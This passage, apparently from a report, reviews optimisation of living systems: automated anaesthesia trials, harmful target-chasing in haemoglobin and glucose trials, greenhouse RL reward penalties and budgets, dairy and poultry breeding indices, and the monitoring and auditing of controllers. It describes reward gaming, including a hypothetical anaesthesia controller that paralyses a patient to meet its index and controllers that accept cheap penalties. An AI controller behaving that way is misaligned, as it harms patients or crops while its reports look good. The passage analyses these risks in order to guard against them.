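Automated anaesthesia has a similar record, with slightly better results for patients. Felippe, Dias and colleagues pooled 17 trials with 1,898 patients in a meta-analysis published in April 2026. Eichhorn's *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (2026) reports that automation increased the time the index spent within 10 points of its target by 17.6%. Patients also spent less time too deeply anaesthetised and no more time too lightly anaesthetised, and doctors could remove their breathing tubes sooner.

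Felippe and colleagues conclude that automation has a "superior safety profile". Apart from earlier removal of the tube, their evidence consists of readings from the index that the controllers were regulating. If the index was misleading in some paralysed patients, the controllers would have kept it on target in those patients too, and the pooled figures would look just as good.

A control loop also improves only what it regulates. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a trial in burn surgery, automated delivery of the painkiller remifentanil using a monitor of the body's response to pain. Depth of anaesthesia, measured by BIS, was on target 37% of the time with automation and 43% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, patients spent more than half of the operation too deeply anaesthetised.

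The trial by Joosten and colleagues is unusual because its main outcome is one that patients would notice. They randomly assigned half of 90 patients aged 60 or over to have automated controllers manage their anaesthetic drugs, fluids and breathing, with one controller for each. Patients took a 30-point test of memory and thinking before surgery and again a week later. The median score fell by one point with manual care and did not change with automation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from zero to three points.

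This result is encouraging but uncertain. The investigators looked after every patient in the automated group, while anaesthetists outside the study looked after the others. Every patient in the automated group also had a catheter in an artery and a monitor of blood flow from the heart, which were optional in the manual group. Some of the benefit could therefore have come from closer attention. Joosten and colleagues also say they cannot tell which controller made the difference. Several of the researchers had financial interests in companies that make such systems, although those companies did not fund the trial.

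Much larger trials, in which people adjusted the drugs, have examined whether aiming for the brain-wave target helps patients. *Bispectral Index-guided Anesthesia for Older Patients Having Noncardiac Surgery* (2026) followed 6,982 patients in China. After a year, 10.2% had died in the group whose anaesthetists used the index and 10.0% in the group whose anaesthetists could not see it. But the average index was 47 in one group and 46 in the other. Skilled anaesthetists hit the target without the monitor, so the trial cannot show whether hitting it helps them keep patients alive.

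A trial in heart surgery is more informative because the reading did change. It included 1,140 patients aged 60 or over, and anaesthetists in one group reduced the drugs when brain activity became suppressed, a sign of very deep anaesthesia. The median time in suppression was 4.0 minutes in that group and 11.7 minutes with usual care, according to *Electroencephalography guided anesthesia and delirium in older adults after cardiac surgery*, a summary from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. Delirium after surgery was not significantly less common in the first group. Suppression may be more a sign of a vulnerable brain than a cause of delirium. If so, a controller could eliminate suppression without reducing delirium.

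### When a better number did harm

In these trials, patients with better readings did no worse than the others. But older trials in two other fields found that patients did worse when doctors pushed a reading closer to normal, even though the reading was accurate.

Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so people with kidney disease become anaemic. Patients with more haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, tend to live longer. Synthetic erythropoietin reliably raises haemoglobin, so aiming for a normal level seemed natural.

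Besarab and colleagues tested this in 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease and published the results in 1998. They aimed for a haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, of 42% (a normal level) in one group and 30% in the other. They stopped the trial early, after 183 deaths in the 42% group and 150 in the 30% group. Within each group, patients with a higher haematocrit died less often, but raising patients' haematocrit did not make them healthier. This is probably because the sickest patients have low values and respond poorly to the drug used to raise them, so a high value is partly a sign of being well.

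CHOIR, which Singh and colleagues published in 2006, enrolled 1,432 people with kidney disease who were not on dialysis. Of those with a haemoglobin target of 13.5 grams per decilitre, 17.5% died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalised with heart failure. Of those with a target of 11.3, 13.5% did. Three years later, the TREAT trial compared a related drug with placebo in about 4,000 people who also had diabetes. There were 53 strokes in the placebo group and 101 in the drug group. Patients taking the drug reported slightly less fatigue, but the additional strokes were an unintended harm.

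Glucose control in intensive care followed a similar course. Very ill people often have high glucose, and those with the highest levels are more likely to die. In 2001, Van den Berghe and colleagues reported that holding glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL cut deaths in a Belgian surgical intensive care unit from 8.0% to 4.6%, and many hospitals adopted the practice. NICE-SUGAR, a 2009 trial of 6,104 patients, tested nearly the same range. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled patients had died, compared with 24.9% of those whose doctors kept glucose at or below 180 mg/dL, or about one extra death for every 38 tightly controlled patients. Severely low glucose occurred in 6.8% of the tightly controlled group and 0.5% of the other.

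The lows may well have caused the deaths, in which case a more skilful controller might have made the tight target safe. A 2023 Belgian trial by Gunst and colleagues comes close to testing this. Software recommended the insulin doses for tight control, and severe lows affected only 1.0% of those patients, against 0.7% with a much looser target. Deaths within 90 days were almost equal, at 10.5% and 10.1%. Patients in this trial received no early feeding through a vein, unlike many in the first Belgian study, so the trials are not strictly comparable. Still, the software appears to have removed most of the danger of the tight target without revealing any benefit.

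### Was an optimiser responsible?

The readings in the sensor recalls and the volunteer studies would have been just as wrong with no controller connected, so the errors were sensor faults.

The haemoglobin trials come closer to gaming. Doctors raised the dose when haemoglobin stayed below target, so the patients who responded least got the most drug. A later analysis of CHOIR linked high doses with worse outcomes, though sicker patients also need higher doses, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A simple feedback controller with the same target would have dosed similarly. But the mistake was in the target, and the doctors gave the expected drug for the expected purpose rather than searching for whichever strategy scored best.

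Better control could make a mistaken target more harmful. Patients in CHOIR's high group reached an average haemoglobin of about 12.6, well short of the 13.5 their doctors were aiming for. A more effective controller would have come closer to the target, probably by giving more of the drug. Tight glucose control is a partial counterexample, where software made a doubtful target less dangerous by avoiding lows. It could do so because severe lows show up in glucose readings, but haemoglobin readings don't show that a stroke is coming.

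Some of the automated systems do search for a best setting. INTELLiVENT looks for the breathing pattern that takes the least work, and the fluid controller in Joosten's trial predicted how much more blood the heart would pump if the patient got more fluid. Neither trial found that this harmed patients. The fluid controller's patients ended up with less surplus fluid than the manual group, though they would be expected to have more if the controller had been overfilling them to improve its score.

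These systems had little opportunity to game their readings, partly because people limited what they could control. In Joosten's trial, an anaesthetist set the muscle relaxant on a separate pump. Suppose a learning controller could give both relaxant and anaesthetic, and was rewarded for keeping the index between 40 and 60 with as little propofol as possible. It could learn that paralysing the patient lowers the index and saves propofol. This would be specification gaming by sensor tampering, and a patient who was still conscious would be unable to tell anyone.

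## Can the biological cost be written into the objective?

Designers who foresaw that a controller might paralyse patients to save propofol could penalise it for using the relaxant, limit the relaxant dose, or score it on whether patients remember their operations. Each change would discourage a harm that the brain-wave index does not detect. Greenhouse researchers have tested similar changes in simulation. For living organisms, the best evidence comes from animal breeding. Breeders selected dairy cows for milk for decades, saw fertility fall, and then changed their breeding objective.

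### Penalties that a controller can afford

The reward in *GreenLight-Gym*, a simulated tomato greenhouse for training controllers, has the same three terms as the greenhouse reward given earlier. It is the value of new fruit, minus the cost of heat, carbon dioxide and light, minus a penalty when the climate goes outside its limits.

The penalty is zero while the temperature is between 15 and 34 °C, relative humidity is between 50 and 85%, and carbon dioxide is between 300 and 1,600 parts per million. Otherwise, it grows in proportion to how far a value is outside its range. The paper presents such penalties as a guard against the kind of loophole seen with simulated lettuce, in which a model that omits the harm of very damp air makes bad conditions look profitable.

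Penalties influence what controllers learn. Over 60 simulated spring days, two RL controllers made more money than fixed rules based on growers' practice and incurred much smaller penalties. The comparison somewhat overstates the controllers' advantage, because nobody had tuned the rules carefully and the test used the same weather as the training. It is also weak evidence about plant health, because the simulated tomatoes never catch a disease.

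When an objective penalizes breaking a limit, the controller still gains by breaking it whenever doing so saves more than the penalty. In their study of RL combined with MPC, van Laatum and colleagues set a penalty of €0.0007 per square metre, every five minutes, for each percentage point of humidity above 90%. This penalty has to represent all the losses from disease in damp air.

Suppose that keeping humidity at 90% on a cold night takes an hour of heating at full power, and that without this heat it would stay at 94%. The situation is invented, but the prices and the boiler's power come from the study:

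| Per square metre | Penalty as published | Penalty ten times lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for an hour at 94% | 3.36 cents | 0.34 cents |
| Heat needed to avoid it | 0.40 cents | 0.40 cents |
| Choice with the higher score | Heat the air | Leave it damp |

With the lighter penalty, the controller gains 0.06 cents by leaving the plants in damp air, and it will do so whenever the same situation arises. The penalty for the tenth damp hour in a row is no larger than for the first. A penalty that rises more steeply the further a reading strays, as the glucose risk score does, discourages large violations more strongly, but the hourly penalty still doesn't grow the longer a violation lasts.

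Ideally, the penalty would equal a grower's expected loss from disease. Matching it to the size of the profit, as van Laatum's team did, helps with training but doesn't estimate that loss. A fixed penalty also shrinks relative to heating costs when heat gets more expensive, even though the plants are no less likely to get sick.

Their new controller optimizes the same reward more effectively. An RL policy proposes a plan for the next hour, and MPC searches for a better plan that ends in nearly the same state. The controller then follows whichever plan scores higher. On 25 days of weather that the policy had not been trained on, the combination scored 54% higher than RL alone and 80% higher than MPC alone. Around half of the gain over RL was financial, and the rest came from smaller penalties, mostly for humidity. The tests were one-day simulations with perfect weather forecasts.

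In a check on a single simulated day, van Laatum and colleagues removed the final comparison between the two plans and always used the MPC plan. Penalties nearly doubled, from 0.021 to 0.041, but profit hardly changed, so an owner looking only at the accounts would not have noticed the increase.

### A budget for broken limits

Instead of guessing the right price, a designer can decide how much violation to allow over a whole crop and let the training find the price. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this with van Henten's simulated lettuce. Their method repeats four steps:

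1. The program grows four simulated crops and adds up how far, and for how long, the air was outside its limits.
2. It compares the total for a crop with a budget of 0.7.
3. If violations exceed the budget, it raises a multiplier, which acts as the price of a violation. If they are below the budget, it lowers the multiplier.
4. It continues training the controller on profit minus the multiplier times the violations.

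The rule for the third step is:

new multiplier = old multiplier + 0.01 × (violations − 0.7)

The multiplier starts at 1. An ordinary controller with a fixed penalty had violations of 0.858 per crop, and at that level one update would raise the multiplier only to 1.0016. If violations stayed at that level for the roughly 520 updates the study's settings allow, the multiplier would reach about 1.8. A policy whose gains from violations outweighed the penalty early in training might therefore lose by them later.

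The main results, again from simulation only, were:

| Controller | Profit (€ per m²) | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 3.78 | 0.858 |
| Budget | 3.54 | 0.695 |
| Budget, new type of network and time of day as an input | 3.89 | 0.698 |

The budget by itself reduced profit by 6.3%, and the controller recovered the money only with a different kind of neural network and information about the time of day. Both additions also improved training without any budget, so a grower could presumably use them to earn more from an unprotected crop. The study's headline figures, 18.65% fewer violations and 2.91% more profit, make protecting the crop look free because they compare only the first and last rows. The profit gain also has an uncertainty of ±3.78 percentage points, so it could easily be zero.

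Somebody still has to choose the budget, and 0.7 is rather generous. By the study's weights, it allows humidity five points above the limit for 100 hours of a 40-day crop, provided nothing else goes wrong. Those hours count the same whether they are scattered over the crop or fall in one four-day stretch. Liu and colleagues describe prolonged deviations as the danger, so a limit on consecutive damp hours might protect the plants better.

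The climate limits are also a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues allow humidity up to 80%, but Mallick and colleagues allowed only 70% for the same simulated lettuce, so a controller could stay within the first limit while exceeding the second all day.

This kind of constraint is weaker than a limit in MPC, which checks its forecast against the limit before every action. The budget applies only during training. In a greenhouse, the finished controller would not count violations or act more cautiously once it had used up the budget, so unusual weather could cause violations to far exceed it.

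### When more stops paying

A designer can also stop rewarding an outcome once there is enough of it. Climate bands already do this to some extent. In *GreenLight-Gym*, air at 70% humidity is penalized no more than air at 60%, so the controller earns no extra reward for using heat to dry air that is already acceptable.

Caps on output are less common in this research. In the 2024 greenhouse contest, the cap on a pot's value left teams little reason to force bigger plants, but the winner could still earn more by crowding in extra pots. A cap limits the reward for one quantity, so a team or an optimiser will look for others that still increase the reward.

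The level of a cap matters too. Zuidhof's station stopped feeding hens once they reached a target weight, which turned out to be too low for many of them to lay. Capping a penalty can even be harmful. *GreenLight-Gym* scales each penalty from 0 to 1, with the top of the scale set by hand. If a program counted everything beyond the top as 1, a greenhouse that was already far too hot could get hotter without increasing the penalty.

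### Forty years of selecting for milk

Animal breeding optimises living bodies, though without sensors or pumps. Breeders score animals, breed from the best, and repeat with the next generation. The score is usually an index, a weighted sum of an animal's estimated genetic merit for several traits. For a long time, most dairy indices were based mainly on milk production.

Between 1964 and 2004, the annual milk yield of US Holstein cows rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. The cows of 2004 also took about 30 days longer to conceive, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019). The University of Minnesota had kept two groups of Holsteins under the same conditions since 1964, breeding one for milk and leaving the other unselected. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected group, while the selected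 group followed the national trend in both, so worse management probably doesn't explain the delay.

Ma and colleagues also compared the animals' genomes and found that the regions selection had changed contained or were near 198 genes with known roles in fertility. Milk-increasing variants in these regions were more likely than variants elsewhere to reduce the pregnancy rate. Selection for milk therefore seems to have made variants that harm fertility more common. Veterinary costs also rose for the selected cows, and Ma and colleagues suspect that the cows' immunity had declined.

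This comes close to specification gaming by a very slow optimiser. The score omitted fertility, selection for a higher score reduced it, and farmers did not want cows that failed to conceive. However, Butler and Moore (2018) write in *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* that the thinking at the time was that better management could make up for any genetic loss of fertility. So breeders had accepted some loss, but had badly underestimated it. They also favoured angular cows, which looked like good milkers. Angular cows have little fat in reserve, and Butler and Moore think choosing them probably reduced fertility further.

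Fertility fell faster in Ireland, where the share of cows that calved after their first insemination dropped from 55% to 44% between 1990 and 2001. Over the same period, imported semen raised the proportion of Holstein genes in the national herd from 8% to 63%. North American breeders had selected Holsteins in barns, on energy-rich feed. On Irish grass, the cows could not eat enough to support the milk they were bred to produce, so they lost condition and often failed to conceive. Part of the harm therefore came from keeping the cows in different conditions from those in which breeders had scored them.

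### Adding fertility to the score

Adding a trait to an index helps only if the trait has enough weight. In an invented example, one bull's daughters give 600 kilograms more milk than the average bull's daughters, but their pregnancy rate is two points lower. A second bull's daughters give 450 kilograms more milk than average, and their pregnancy rate is one point higher. With milk worth 10 cents a kilogram, the first bull scores €60 and the second €45. If the index also counts fertility at €10 a point, the first bull's score falls to €40 and the second's rises to €55. At €4 a point, the first bull still ranks higher, with €52 to the second's €49, so breeders could go on making cows less fertile while using an index that includes fertility.

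In 2001, Irish breeders adopted an index based on farm profit, and fertility later came to account for 35% of its total weight. The US national index added fertility in 2003. It had included milk yield since 1971, and udder health and productive life (how long a cow remains in the herd) since 1994, according to VanRaden (2004), *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*.

The average interval between calvings lengthened by 1.25 days a year between 1990 and 2000, but from the mid-2000s it levelled off or shortened in many countries, as Butler and Moore report. In the US, the daughter pregnancy rate (the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period) has risen since 2000.

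The new indices do not fully explain the improvement in fertility. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* points out that the US pregnancy rate has risen faster than the cows' genetic merit for it. Farms also improved their management, notably with programmes that use hormones to time insemination. The rise began before fertility entered the US index. Selection for productive life may have contributed to this early rise, because farmers often cull cows that don't conceive, but better management is at least as plausible a cause.

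Breeders of Norwegian Red cattle had included fertility and health in the index for decades. Between 1985 and 2005, while fertility was declining in dairy cattle worldwide, several measures of it stayed roughly constant in this breed. This comparison is weaker than the one in Minnesota because Norwegian farms differ from American ones in other ways. Denmark, Finland and Sweden have included fertility in their indexes since 1994, and *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* notes that the genetic merit of Holstein bulls for fertility has increased there.

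An Irish experiment suggests that low fertility is partly separable from high milk yield, so a broader breeding index could do more than trade one for the other. Researchers assembled two groups of cows with similar genetic merit for milk, but good or poor genetic merit for fertility. Both groups gave similar amounts of milk. In the poor-fertility group, 36% of the recorded cycles had a fault, either ovulation without the usual signs of heat or signs of heat without ovulation, compared with 2% in the good-fertility group. Breeders selecting on milk alone had no reason to prefer the more fertile cows, but an index that includes fertility gives them a reason to do so.

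Breeding restores fertility slowly, partly for the same reason that fertility declined slowly. According to *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, inherited differences account for only about 4% of the variation in daughter pregnancy rate. The genetic correlation between pregnancy rate and protein yield is −0.18, which is weak enough to miss in a single herd, but its effect adds up over forty years of selection. Breeders need many records to detect such small effects. *The role of a national evaluation system in promoting dairy sustainability* reports that the US database holds more than 100 million lactation records and more than nine million genotypes. No greenhouse controller has a comparable body of data on plant disease.

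### Who sets the weights?

The US index, Net Merit, has kept growing. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* lists the traits in the 2021 version, which include infections of the udder and womb, several metabolic diseases, and the survival of cows and heifers. The April 2025 version has 12 individual traits and five composites but no newly evaluated traits, according to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's notes on that month's changes (CDCB, 2025).

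Each trait's weight depends on its effect on profit. CDCB's *Lifetime Merit Indexes* describes the 2025 revision as a response to dairy prices, with more weight on butterfat and on cow and heifer survival, and less on protein and productive life. Weighting traits by profit improves health as long as illness is expensive. A painful condition that costs the farmer nothing would get no weight, however well breeders could measure it, so the index still reflects the owner's choice of what to value.

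Countries also weigh the same traits differently. *The ideal dairy cow for pasture-based systems* compared how national indices rank the same Holstein-Friesian bulls, where a correlation of 1 means complete agreement. Five North American and European indices correlated at 0.74 on average with one another, but at only 0.49 with the Irish and New Zealand indices, which are designed for cows that graze. A bull that one country's index rates as excellent may therefore be mediocre on another's. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between farms, so there may be no single correct set of weights.

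### Choosing hens by the cage

Poultry breeders faced a harm that is harder to record. Hens in shared cages may peck and even kill one another, and a breeder who scores each bird on her own eggs doesn't count what she does to the others. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, give the missing sum. With n birds in a cage:

total genetic effect = effect on the bird's own result + (n − 1) × effect on each cage mate's result

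For example, a hen in a nine-bird cage might have genes for aggression that let her lay ten more eggs but make each of the other eight birds lay three fewer. Her own record would show a gain of ten eggs, although the cage as a whole would lose 14. Her genes would spread if breeders selected the best individual hens, but would be removed if they selected the best cages.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) tested the second method on White Leghorns. Muir housed each family together and kept or rejected the whole family based on its results. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%. Hens sharing a cage then died at about the same rate as unselected hens living alone (9.1%). The number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because more hens survived.

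A later side-by-side test is better evidence, since conditions can differ between years. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a comparison of three lines of hens from the same commercial stock. The first was an unselected control, and the second was the line selected by group. The third was the commercial line, which the breeding company had selected for about 20 more years based on how hens performed in single cages. The commercial hens laid the most eggs in single cages. In cages of 12, 89% of them had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of the control hens and 20% of the group-selected hens.

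Like a greenhouse simulator, the single cage left out something that matters in use, in this case the other birds. Selection in single cages improved the hens' score there but made them more dangerous to each other in groups. The hens had untrimmed beaks and full light, so the 89% figure is not typical of commercial farms, which trim beaks and dim the lights to prevent these deaths.

Selection by group has worked less well under commercial conditions. Ellen and colleagues describe a six-generation programme in which a breeding company chose individually housed hens by how long their relatives survived in family cages. In the three generations that could be compared with a control group, the selected hens lived 13 days longer, 12 days less and 19 days longer than the control hens. One reason is that breeders had to choose parents before they knew how long most of the relatives would live.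 Survival also varied by 20% between two locations within the same generation, which can easily hide a modest genetic gain. The method is also untested in large flocks, where it is hard to tell which birds affect which.

### Harms that nobody has listed

The history of the US index supports the criticism that designers can add a harm only after somebody has noticed it and found a way to measure it. Fertility had been falling for almost forty years when designers added it to the index, and a crop or a patient may not survive that long a delay.

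The new measure can have gaps too. Daughter pregnancy rate depends on how soon a cow becomes pregnant, and *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* lists several ways it can improve. A cow may ovulate sooner after calving or carry a pregnancy more reliably, but she may just show stronger signs of heat, so staff inseminate her sooner. The rate also doesn't count how many inseminations she needed. *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index summarizing fertility outcomes* reports that this omission led researchers to look for additional measures, and the US began evaluating conception rates in 2010.

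More powerful selection can increase a cost that the broader index still leaves out. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* examined French dairy cattle before and after breeders began choosing bulls by their DNA instead of waiting for their daughters' records. In Holsteins, yearly progress on the total merit index rose by a third, but the yearly increase in inbreeding, calculated from pedigrees, rose from 0.09 to 0.49 percentage points. At the new rate, 13 years would add as much inbreeding as a mating between first cousins. Faster selection did not make this cost inevitable, since in Montbéliarde cattle progress on the index rose by half with no significant change in the growth of inbreeding.

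The criticism is weaker against objectives that score a broad result instead of a list of harms. Muir did not have to record who pecked whom, or even know that pecking was the problem, because anything that killed hens or stopped them laying lowered the family's score. His group-selected hens also survived heat better than the other lines, though he had not selected for that. In pigs, one generation of selection for a pig's effect on its pen mates' growth produced no difference in growth, but the pigs did less ear biting and caused less tail damage. Scoring productive life in cattle works similarly, since a disease missing from the index can still make a cow leave the herd early. Keeping a new policy close to one known to be safe also needs no list of harms, though it limits how much the new policy can improve.

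Broad results still miss suffering that doesn't reduce output, such as the hunger of broiler breeders. They also arrive late, as the breeding company found when it had to choose hens before their relatives had died. Greenhouse controllers pose a more basic problem because most of them learn in simulators. Rewarding a controller for every plant that survives to harvest would change nothing in a simulator where plants cannot fall ill. The score would have to come from real crops, and a lettuce controller that needed 100 crops of 40 days each would take 11 years to train in a single greenhouse.

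## Does monitoring catch what the objective leaves out?

Breeders could add fertility to the dairy index only because farms had recorded which cows conceived. Such monitoring can reveal a harm that the objective omits, but it protects the organism only if someone responds in time. The 2024 dwarf tomato contest is a useful test because its organisers published what went wrong in the greenhouses and who stepped in.

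### Two months without the programmers

From 15 September until harvest, the teams could neither visit their compartments nor change their software. They followed the crop on a public dashboard, which displayed the last two days of data and summaries of energy use and costs. A team that saw its algorithm failing badly could ask to intervene. The organisers agreed only when the whole crop was at risk or the cause was outside the team's control. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* describes these problems:

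| Problem | Who or what responded | When |
|---|---|---|
| Late data and lost sensor connections | The algorithms, with fallback settings | During the outage |
| Trigger's algorithm stopped watering | The team | No date published |
| Trigger's camera software misjudged red fruit | The team, by harvesting earlier | End of the crop |
| Whiteflies in Tomatonuts' compartment | The team, by harvesting about 10 days earlier | End of the crop |
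| IDEAS's plants grew into one another | Greenhouse staff, who separated them by hand | Nearly seven weeks after planting |
| Every compartment harvested too late | Nobody | Discovered afterwards |

The fallbacks worked well, and all the algorithms ran for over two months without crashing. One simple precaution was to send the greenhouse its settings for the next few days, so it could keep running if the connection failed. Software can easily recognise missing data, but Trigger's watering failed while the data were still arriving.

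Trigger's algorithm timed watering by the weight of some pots on a scale. The number of pots on the scale was supposed to change with the plant spacing, and the team had left instructions for this. The arrangement caused the algorithm to stop watering completely, probably because it misinterpreted the weight. For example, if a scale holds more pots than the software is set for, the software overestimates the weight of each pot and treats it as wet. This was a control fault rather than gaming, since dry plants would have lowered the team's score.

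The greenhouse already had the instruments needed to catch it. Three pots in each compartment had soil moisture sensors, and the greenhouse measured how much water drained away. A rule that compared these readings with the scale, or raised an alarm after a day without watering, would have been enough. A monitor that checked only average water use would have found no shortage, because over the first 70 days Trigger gave each pot more water on average than any other team (93 millilitres a day).

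Tomatonuts intervened because they feared that whiteflies would damage the fruit, although the organisers' pest experts did not consider the insects' numbers risky. The intervention may have helped for a different reason, by moving the harvest closer to the most profitable date. The team still harvested later than that date. If the organisers' estimate of it is right, the algorithm on its own would have been 15 to 21 days late.

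Greenhouse staff inspected the compartments regularly and made repairs when they noticed a fault or somebody saw something odd in the data. The organisers say that a fully autonomous greenhouse would need to include these checks in its control loop. Some would be hard to automate. As plants toppled near harvest, canopy height calculated from camera images fell in every compartment except IDEAS's, where the tangled plants propped one another up. An alarm for falling canopy height would have gone off for the other five crops but not for IDEAS's.

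Teams could also install extra sensors, including a chlorophyll fluorescence camera, which detects light that leaves give off and can reveal stress. The teams said the camera gave valuable information, but that they did not always know how to act on it. A stressed leaf might need more water or less light, and the wrong response could make things worse. The teams also did not know how far they could rely on the extra sensors.

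A reading like this may be more useful to a person than to a controller. The organisers left crop health out of the objective because its effect on yield and profit is hard to quantify. Monitoring does not require that figure, because the reading only has to be good enough to show when someone should look at the plants.

Staff also took measurements that the algorithms never received. On 7 October, 22 October and 5 November, they picked, counted and weighed the fruit of six plants in each compartment. The organisers later used these samples to estimate the best harvest dates. In most compartments, the plants carried less fruit at the final harvest than in the last sample. Differences between plants could explain this, but staff had also seen fallen fruit. The loss did not affect the price, because every team's pots still had more ripe fruit than counted towards it.

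### Auditing a reward before planting

Monitoring can also start before a controller is used on a crop. In *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, Bie, Xu and Wang (2026) propose auditing how a simulator-trained controller earns its reward. A high total reward could come from good growing conditions or from an error in the simulator, and the total alone doesn't show which.

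The audit begins by splitting part of the reward into named pieces. Bie and colleagues train controllers in GreenLight-Gym, the simulated tomato greenhouse, with this reward:

reward = 0.7 × original reward + 0.3 × (sum of seven parts)

The parts score how close the temperature is to its target, whether heating and ventilation move it in the right direction, and the use of carbon dioxide, humidity control, lamps, screens and equipment in general. For example, injecting carbon dioxide earns points only in daylight, with enough sun, nearly closed vents and a concentration below 800 parts per million. Injecting it at night or with the vents open loses points. The humidity part uses the vapour pressure deficit, a measure of how much more water the air could hold. Its comfortable range is 0.5 to 1.2 kilopascals, which at 20 °C means a relative humidity of about 49 to 79%. If a controller made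 money by keeping the air very damp, an engineer could see the humidity score fall while the total rose.

These scores mean little if the simulated air doesn't behave like real air, so the next step is to calibrate the simulator. Bie and colleagues ran it with equipment settings recorded in the 2020 cherry tomato contest and compared the simulated climate with the measured one. They tried 24 sets of values for 12 physical properties, such as air leakage and lamp capacity. They chose one set using the first half of each three-day recording and tested it on the second half.

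On average, the error fell by 0.18 °C for temperature, 4.3 percentage points for humidity and 563 parts per million for carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide figure depends heavily on one compartment, Automatoes, where the error fell by 1,759 parts per million, compared with 63 to 113 in the other three. Automatoes' temperature error grew by 0.83 °C, which the study's rules allowed because the increase was below 1 °C. The averages also count three of the four compartments twice, because Bie and colleagues prepared the data in two ways that gave identical results for those three.

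The third step is to calculate the same seven scores from records of real greenhouses. This exposed an error in the comparison. The simulator added up 96 scores a day, while the real records gave one, so the temperature scores seemed to differ by about five units. Once the scales matched, the temperature scores differed by 0.07 to 0.10. Calibration then brought the simulator's scores about 17% closer to the real ones overall, though only 62 of 112 individual comparisons improved.

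Bie and colleagues also checked whether the teams with the best scores had the highest yields. The rank correlation between score and yield (1 would mean identical orders) was 0.83 for the 2018 cucumbers, 0.20 for the 2020 cherry tomatoes and 0.03 for the 2024 dwarf tomatoes. With only six cucumber teams, a correlation that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The seven scores also leave out plant spacing, which strongly affected the 2024 result.

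Finally, the audit approximates the controller with simple rules. For each piece of equipment, a program builds a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about readings such as temperature and sunlight that ends in a predicted setting. The better the tree predicts what the controller does, the more easily a grower can check its behaviour. With at most four questions in a row, the trees explained these shares of the variation in each setting:

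| Equipment | Original reward | Reward with named parts |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal screen | 65% | 84% |
| Lamps | 63% | 84% |
| Blackout screen | 59% | 75% |
| Heating | 73% | 76% |
| Vents | 66% | 69% |
| Carbon dioxide | 75% | 76% |

The advantage disappeared in the calibrated simulator, where the trees explained about 94% with either reward. The controllers may also have been unusually easy to describe. Each one started from the settings of a rule-based controller and could change them only within limits, so it was already mostly following rules and had little room to find a loophole.

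In the audit, wind speed was the most informative reading for predicting lamp use under both rewards, where a grower would expect sunlight. There may be a sound reason, since wind cools a greenhouse and lamps give off heat, but the controller may equally have learned a coincidence in the weather data. An engineer who sees this rule in the audit could investigate it before the controller runs a real greenhouse.

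Bie and colleagues present the audit as a check to make before greenhouse trials. They ran no controller on real plants, calibrated the simulator to only one facility, and measured equipment use by its settings rather than the energy consumed. Some calibrated values lay at the edge of the range they searched, so these values may not describe the real equipment.

The study also did not test whether the audit can catch gaming. Researchers could test this by training some controllers on a reward with a known loophole and asking engineers to pick them out from the audit alone. Pan and colleagues did run a test of this kind on their detectors of bad policies. Even an audit that passed such a test would miss damage that appears only in the plants, such as yellow leaves, because its seven scores come from the air and the equipment.

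### What barn sensors measure

Sensors on farms do measure the animals themselves, but they cover some aspects of welfare much better than others. Pastorelli, Iacono and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare*, sorted 100 studies of precision livestock farming by the 13 welfare indicators in a European Commission framework:

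| Indicator | Studies |
|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 27 |
| Thermal stress | 20 |
| Disease | 13 |
| Locomotion, including lameness | 12 |
| Body condition | 8 |
| Deaths | 5 |
| Injuries | 5 |
| Comfort when resting | 3 |
| Metabolic health | 3 |
| Individual or group housing | 3 |
| Indoor stocking density | 1 |
| Relationship between animals and people | 0 |
| Use of antimicrobial drugs | 0 |

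The first category is broader than its name suggests, since it also includes feeding, drinking and resting. The counts measure research interest, not how many farms use a sensor or how well it works. Pastorelli and colleagues searched only one database, so they may have missed relevant work, and they did not formally assess the quality of the studies.

The gaps still matter for automated farms. Tuyttens and colleagues feared that automation would worsen the relationship between animals and people, but none of the reviewed studies used sensors to examine it. Only four studies covered stocking density or housing, which the owner decides.

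Drug use is easier to check because, as Pastorelli and colleagues point out, farms and vets usually record it in other systems. These records could reveal harm that doesn't show in a controller's own figures. If a farm buys more antibiotics each month, the flock may be getting sicker even though the birds are still growing on schedule. The FDA's advice to display how much treatment a medical device is giving follows the same reasoning.

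Stress hormones offer another independent check. Laboratories can measure them in hair or droppings, which avoids the stress of taking blood. The results come too late for hour-to-hour control, but they can show stress over a longer period. An inspector could use them to compare flocks or herds under different controllers.

More sensors also mean more false alarms. Pastorelli and colleagues warn that systems predicting deaths can tire staff with false alerts. Staff could therefore be slower to help a sick animal, even in a barn with better sensors.

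### Explaining a closed loop to outsiders

A farm that monitors its animals well may still not share the readings. In *A Framework for Transparency in Precision Livestock Farming*, Elliott and Werkheiser (2023) set out what developers and farms should consider disclosing. They ask who needs the information, what those people need to know, what makes it hard to provide, and how to overcome those obstacles. Their argument is philosophical, and they present no data on whether disclosure improves animals' lives.

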